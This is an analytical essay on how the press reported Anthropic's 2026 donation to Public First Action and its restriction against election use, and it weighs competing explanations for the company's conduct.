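Few outlets noticed the April disclosure. Transformer examined it closely and wrote about election law, an ambiguity that had suited Public First Action, and how little campaign money supporters of AI regulation might have. It did not suggest that Anthropic was trying to limit the damage from its fight with the Trump administration.

The damage-control interpretation is attributed to Exame, a Brazilian magazine, but nine searches in Portuguese found no such article. Its date, sources and reasons for judging Anthropic's motive are therefore unknown, and it is uncertain whether Exame held this view. The interpretation is only a hypothesis and needs other evidence to support it.

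If Exame published something in April, it probably relied on Transformer, since no other outlet is known to have reported the restriction that month. But Transformer's story does not mention the Pentagon, the supply chain risk designation or the lawsuits. It mentions Trump only once, as Taylor Budowich's former boss. Anyone who connected the disclosure to the conflict had to rely on something other than Transformer's story, perhaps just the dates.

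### What Transformer concluded

Transformer called the news a "revelation" and an "admission", which implies that Anthropic had been hiding something, but the story's actual claims were more careful. It reported that Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after a question about the contractor ban. It did not accuse the company of breaking the ban or say that the ban was the reason for the restriction.

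It was more willing to draw conclusions about the two months of silence. "By not correcting the record", it wrote, the two sides had let "the perception of electoral firepower" persist without having to use any. The advantages it lists belong mostly to Public First Action. It only implies Anthropic's advantage, which was that people thought the company was a force in the midterms although it had not paid for any campaign ads.

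Transformer worried mainly that candidates who favour AI safeguards were "even more outgunned" than people had believed. The network's later fundraising eased much of that concern.

A week later, Transformer cited the restriction in a follow-up about secrecy, because it meant that anonymous donors had supplied the nonprofit's $5.5 million for the super PACs. Transformer found this ironic because the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue. It noted that Leading the Future, which it described as the accelerationist side, named its super PAC donors, although that network also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not disclose its donors. Michael Cohen, who had given openly to one of the Public First super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

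The sum in question has since more than quadrupled. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) cites FEC filings showing that, by the start of November, Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First. If Public First Action kept to the restriction, all $24.3 million came from other donors. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had contributed, but he did not name them or give amounts.

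### Who did their own reporting

Hardly anyone repeated Transformer's story. Later reports of the restriction mostly came from Anthropic or Public First themselves.

| Outlet | Date in 2026 | What it reported | Where it got the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | April 13–15 | The gift could not be used to influence federal elections | Its own question to Anthropic |
| Transformer, follow-up | The next week | At least $5.5 million for the super PACs came from other donors | Its first story and FEC filings |
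| Washington Post | May 23 | The gift could not pay for election ads | Unclear |
| CNBC | July 9 | The gift was for public education and not for political purposes | A Public First spokesman |
| Axios | July 22 | Neither gift could be used to influence a candidate's election | Anthropic's announcement |
| Sledge | October 29 | Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections | Anthropic's announcement |

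The Washington Post appears to have been the first large newspaper to mention the limit, in a story by Nitasha Tiku, Ian Duncan and Gerrit De Vynck about a tech industry super PAC that was running ads about ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. In April, Transformer had named the Post among the outlets that assumed Anthropic was paying for super PACs, so the Post corrected its account within six weeks. It may have confirmed the limit with Anthropic or taken it from Transformer.

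Of the other outlets in the table, only CNBC clearly got its own confirmation, which came from Public First Action rather than Anthropic. This is the best independent support for Transformer's report, although the two organisations had the same interest in giving that account. No outlet has reported seeing the grant agreement.

Where these outlets mentioned the restriction, none explained it as a response to the administration. Sledge mentioned it in half a sentence. Reuters, covering the second gift in July, called it Anthropic's "latest move to influence U.S. policy" and linked it to Washington's growing interest in overseeing AI. Reuters therefore portrayed Anthropic as seeking more influence, which does not fit well with the idea that it was retreating.

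### Stories that still treated it as election money

Some outlets continued to describe Anthropic as a source of campaign money. In May, Bloomberg (2026) covered a complaint against Leading the Future's super PACs and, in the story's abstract, described the rival super PACs as "funded by Anthropic PBC". If the restriction held, the company had given the rival super PACs nothing. Amodei and some employees had donated to them, but "Anthropic PBC" refers to the company itself.

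Even CNBC, which reported the restriction correctly, counted Anthropic's $20 million as election money. It wrote that the two networks had raised more than $200 million and would spend it on the rest of the primaries and the general election. CNBC reported $125 million for Leading the Future and $80 million for Public First Action, which together exceed $200 million only if they include Anthropic's donation.

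The day before the election, Koltai introduced Public First Action as having received $40 million from Anthropic, then turned directly to ads by "the Super PACs funded by PFA". The sentence about the $40 million links to Anthropic's July announcement, which states the restriction in its first paragraph, but a reader who did not follow the link would naturally conclude that Anthropic had paid for the ads. Campaign Legal Center, whose September report counted Anthropic among donors trying to elect candidates, described all of these donors as spending "to buy political influence". That broader charge is easier to defend, since paying for policy advocacy is also a way to gain influence.

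The mistake may have lasted so long partly because it made a better story. From the first day, outlets presented the gift as one half of a contest between AI companies. Semafor wrote that it was "setting up a fight with rival and top political spender OpenAI". But on paper, neither company was paying for election campaigns. Anthropic's gift was restricted, and, as Transformer pointed out, OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms and its president, Greg Brockman, gives in a "personal capacity".

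### Compliance with the contractor ban

Four explanations of Anthropic's conduct are plausible, and more than one can be true because they do not all explain the same part of it. Anthropic attached a condition to its gift, said nothing about it for two months, and then revealed it. A legal worry, for example, could explain the condition without explaining the silence.

The legal interpretation is that Anthropic restricted the gift because federal contractors may not pay for federal election campaigns. No outlet has argued this in full. Transformer came closest by raising it as a question, and Covington's lawyers recommend similar precautions to contractors in general. Anthropic has never publicly given the ban as its reason.

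If this explanation is right, the condition should date from before the money changed hands, and its wording should follow election law. Anthropic should also have felt no need to announce it, because the law bars contractors from contributing but does not require them to publicise their precautions. The best evidence is Anthropic's April statement that its gift could not be used to "influence federal elections", which is almost exactly what the ban covers. Perplexity, another AI company with government business, was careful too. Its $100,000 for Leading the Future came from Perplex AI, which Transformer calls a "technically separate entity".

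Anthropic's silence is harder to explain by concern about the contractor ban. A contractor worried about the ban should have wanted Birnbaum's Bloomberg headline about money for candidates corrected at once, because a watchdog could have quoted it in a complaint. Anthropic's lawyers may have thought a correction would only draw attention to the question, and the FEC could not act on a complaint at the time. Still, a short statement to Bloomberg would have taken little effort.

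### Limiting the damage

Exame supposedly saw the disclosure as damage control, but it is unclear what damage Anthropic would have been trying to limit. The company may have wanted to stop a story that it had broken campaign finance law, or to calm an administration that saw it as a political opponent.

If the first version is right, we would expect Anthropic to answer a reporter's legal question quickly and conclusively. It did, but so would almost any company whose donation was legal. This version is probably true in a weak sense, but we can infer little from it about Anthropic's relations with the president.

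The second version makes stronger predictions. If it is right, Anthropic would have made sure that officials heard the news and lowered its political profile afterwards, and there would be some sign that the gift had annoyed the White House. The best argument for it is the timing. Transformer's story appeared within a week of the D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend the Pentagon's designation, and days before Amodei met the White House chief of staff. Anthropic therefore had good reason not to look like it was funding a campaign against the president's AI policy.

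However, those dates depended on when Transformer asked its question. Anthropic did not volunteer the information, and Transformer is a small specialist publication. The company could have repeated the news in a press release or told a larger newspaper, but for three months it put nothing about the restriction on its website. If it wanted to reassure the White House through the press, it did so poorly. It could have told officials privately, but that would not have required Transformer.

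Anthropic's lobbying can support either interpretation. On April 21, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that the company had spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter, up from $360,000 a year earlier. OpenAI had spent $1 million, and Meta, the biggest spender among the large technology companies, $7.1 million. Axios wrote that Anthropic was "flooding the zone" in Washington while it fought the Pentagon in court. Companies lobby more when they need to repair relations, but one trying to seem less political would not usually more than quadruple its lobbying budget.

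Fortune (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic, "unlike nearly every other major tech company", had "refused to flatter or appease the White House". This describes the company's overall approach, and Anthropic could still have made one conciliatory statement in April. Shultz takes the opposite view, criticizing the company's "clammy efforts to get into the good graces of the Trump Administration", but he cites Tom Brown's donations to Republicans as evidence and does not discuss the April disclosure.

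### Keeping a useful ambiguity

Transformer is the main source for the view that the confusion was useful and that nobody wanted to end it. It describes February's announcement as "vague", says the ambiguity "likely helped" Public First Action, and reports that neither organisation had corrected the record. It does not say that Anthropic planned the confusion.

If Anthropic was protecting the ambiguity, we would expect it to stay quiet while silence carried little risk and speak only when that changed. The sequence of events fits this well. For two months, Anthropic did not correct several prominent stories that misdescribed its gift, including some that attributed the claim about campaign spending to the company itself. It spoke when a reporter raised the possibility that the gift was illegal, which was the first time silence could have hurt it more than the truth.

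But companies regularly leave inaccurate stories uncorrected, often just because a correction would bring the story back. The ambiguity had benefits for Anthropic, but it also made a contractor look like an election donor and gave the president's allies a reason to resent the company.

The July announcement is stronger evidence against deliberate vagueness. Anthropic put the restriction in the first paragraph, next to the amount, with more than three months of the campaign left. It could probably have stayed vague, since so few people had noticed Transformer's report. Anthropic may have been explicit because the restriction was already public and another vague announcement would have looked dishonest, especially after CNBC had reported the limit twelve days earlier. That would explain why the ambiguity ended, but it would not show whether anyone had intended it.

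### A preference for public education

Anthropic gave the simplest explanation, which was that it wanted to fund public education and policy work and so restricted its donation to those purposes. Public First's spokesman told CNBC much the same.

If this view is right, we would expect the restriction to go further than the law requires and Anthropic to have kept it for later gifts. The July wording fits both expectations, although state laws might explain part of its extra breadth.

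The network's election ads also give this explanation some support. Koltai studied more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that ads paid for by the two AI networks often did not mention AI. In Texas, the Public First network promoted the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred with ads that took different tones on Trump, and neither ad mentioned AI. Such ads may elect people who will vote for safeguards, but they teach viewers nothing about AI. A company that wanted the public to understand AI would have had good reason not to fund them.

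Anthropic's creation of AnthroPAC on April 3 suggests that the company does not dislike election spending in general. Bloomberg Government described that committee as a way for the company to support preferred candidates, even though the money comes from employees. The choice of Public First Action is stronger evidence, because the group has three super PACs attached. Anthropic could have avoided campaigns altogether by supporting a charity, although charities face tighter limits on lobbying. A week after the disclosure, the group's spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, told Transformer that it was working to raise the public's call for safeguards "in an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy".
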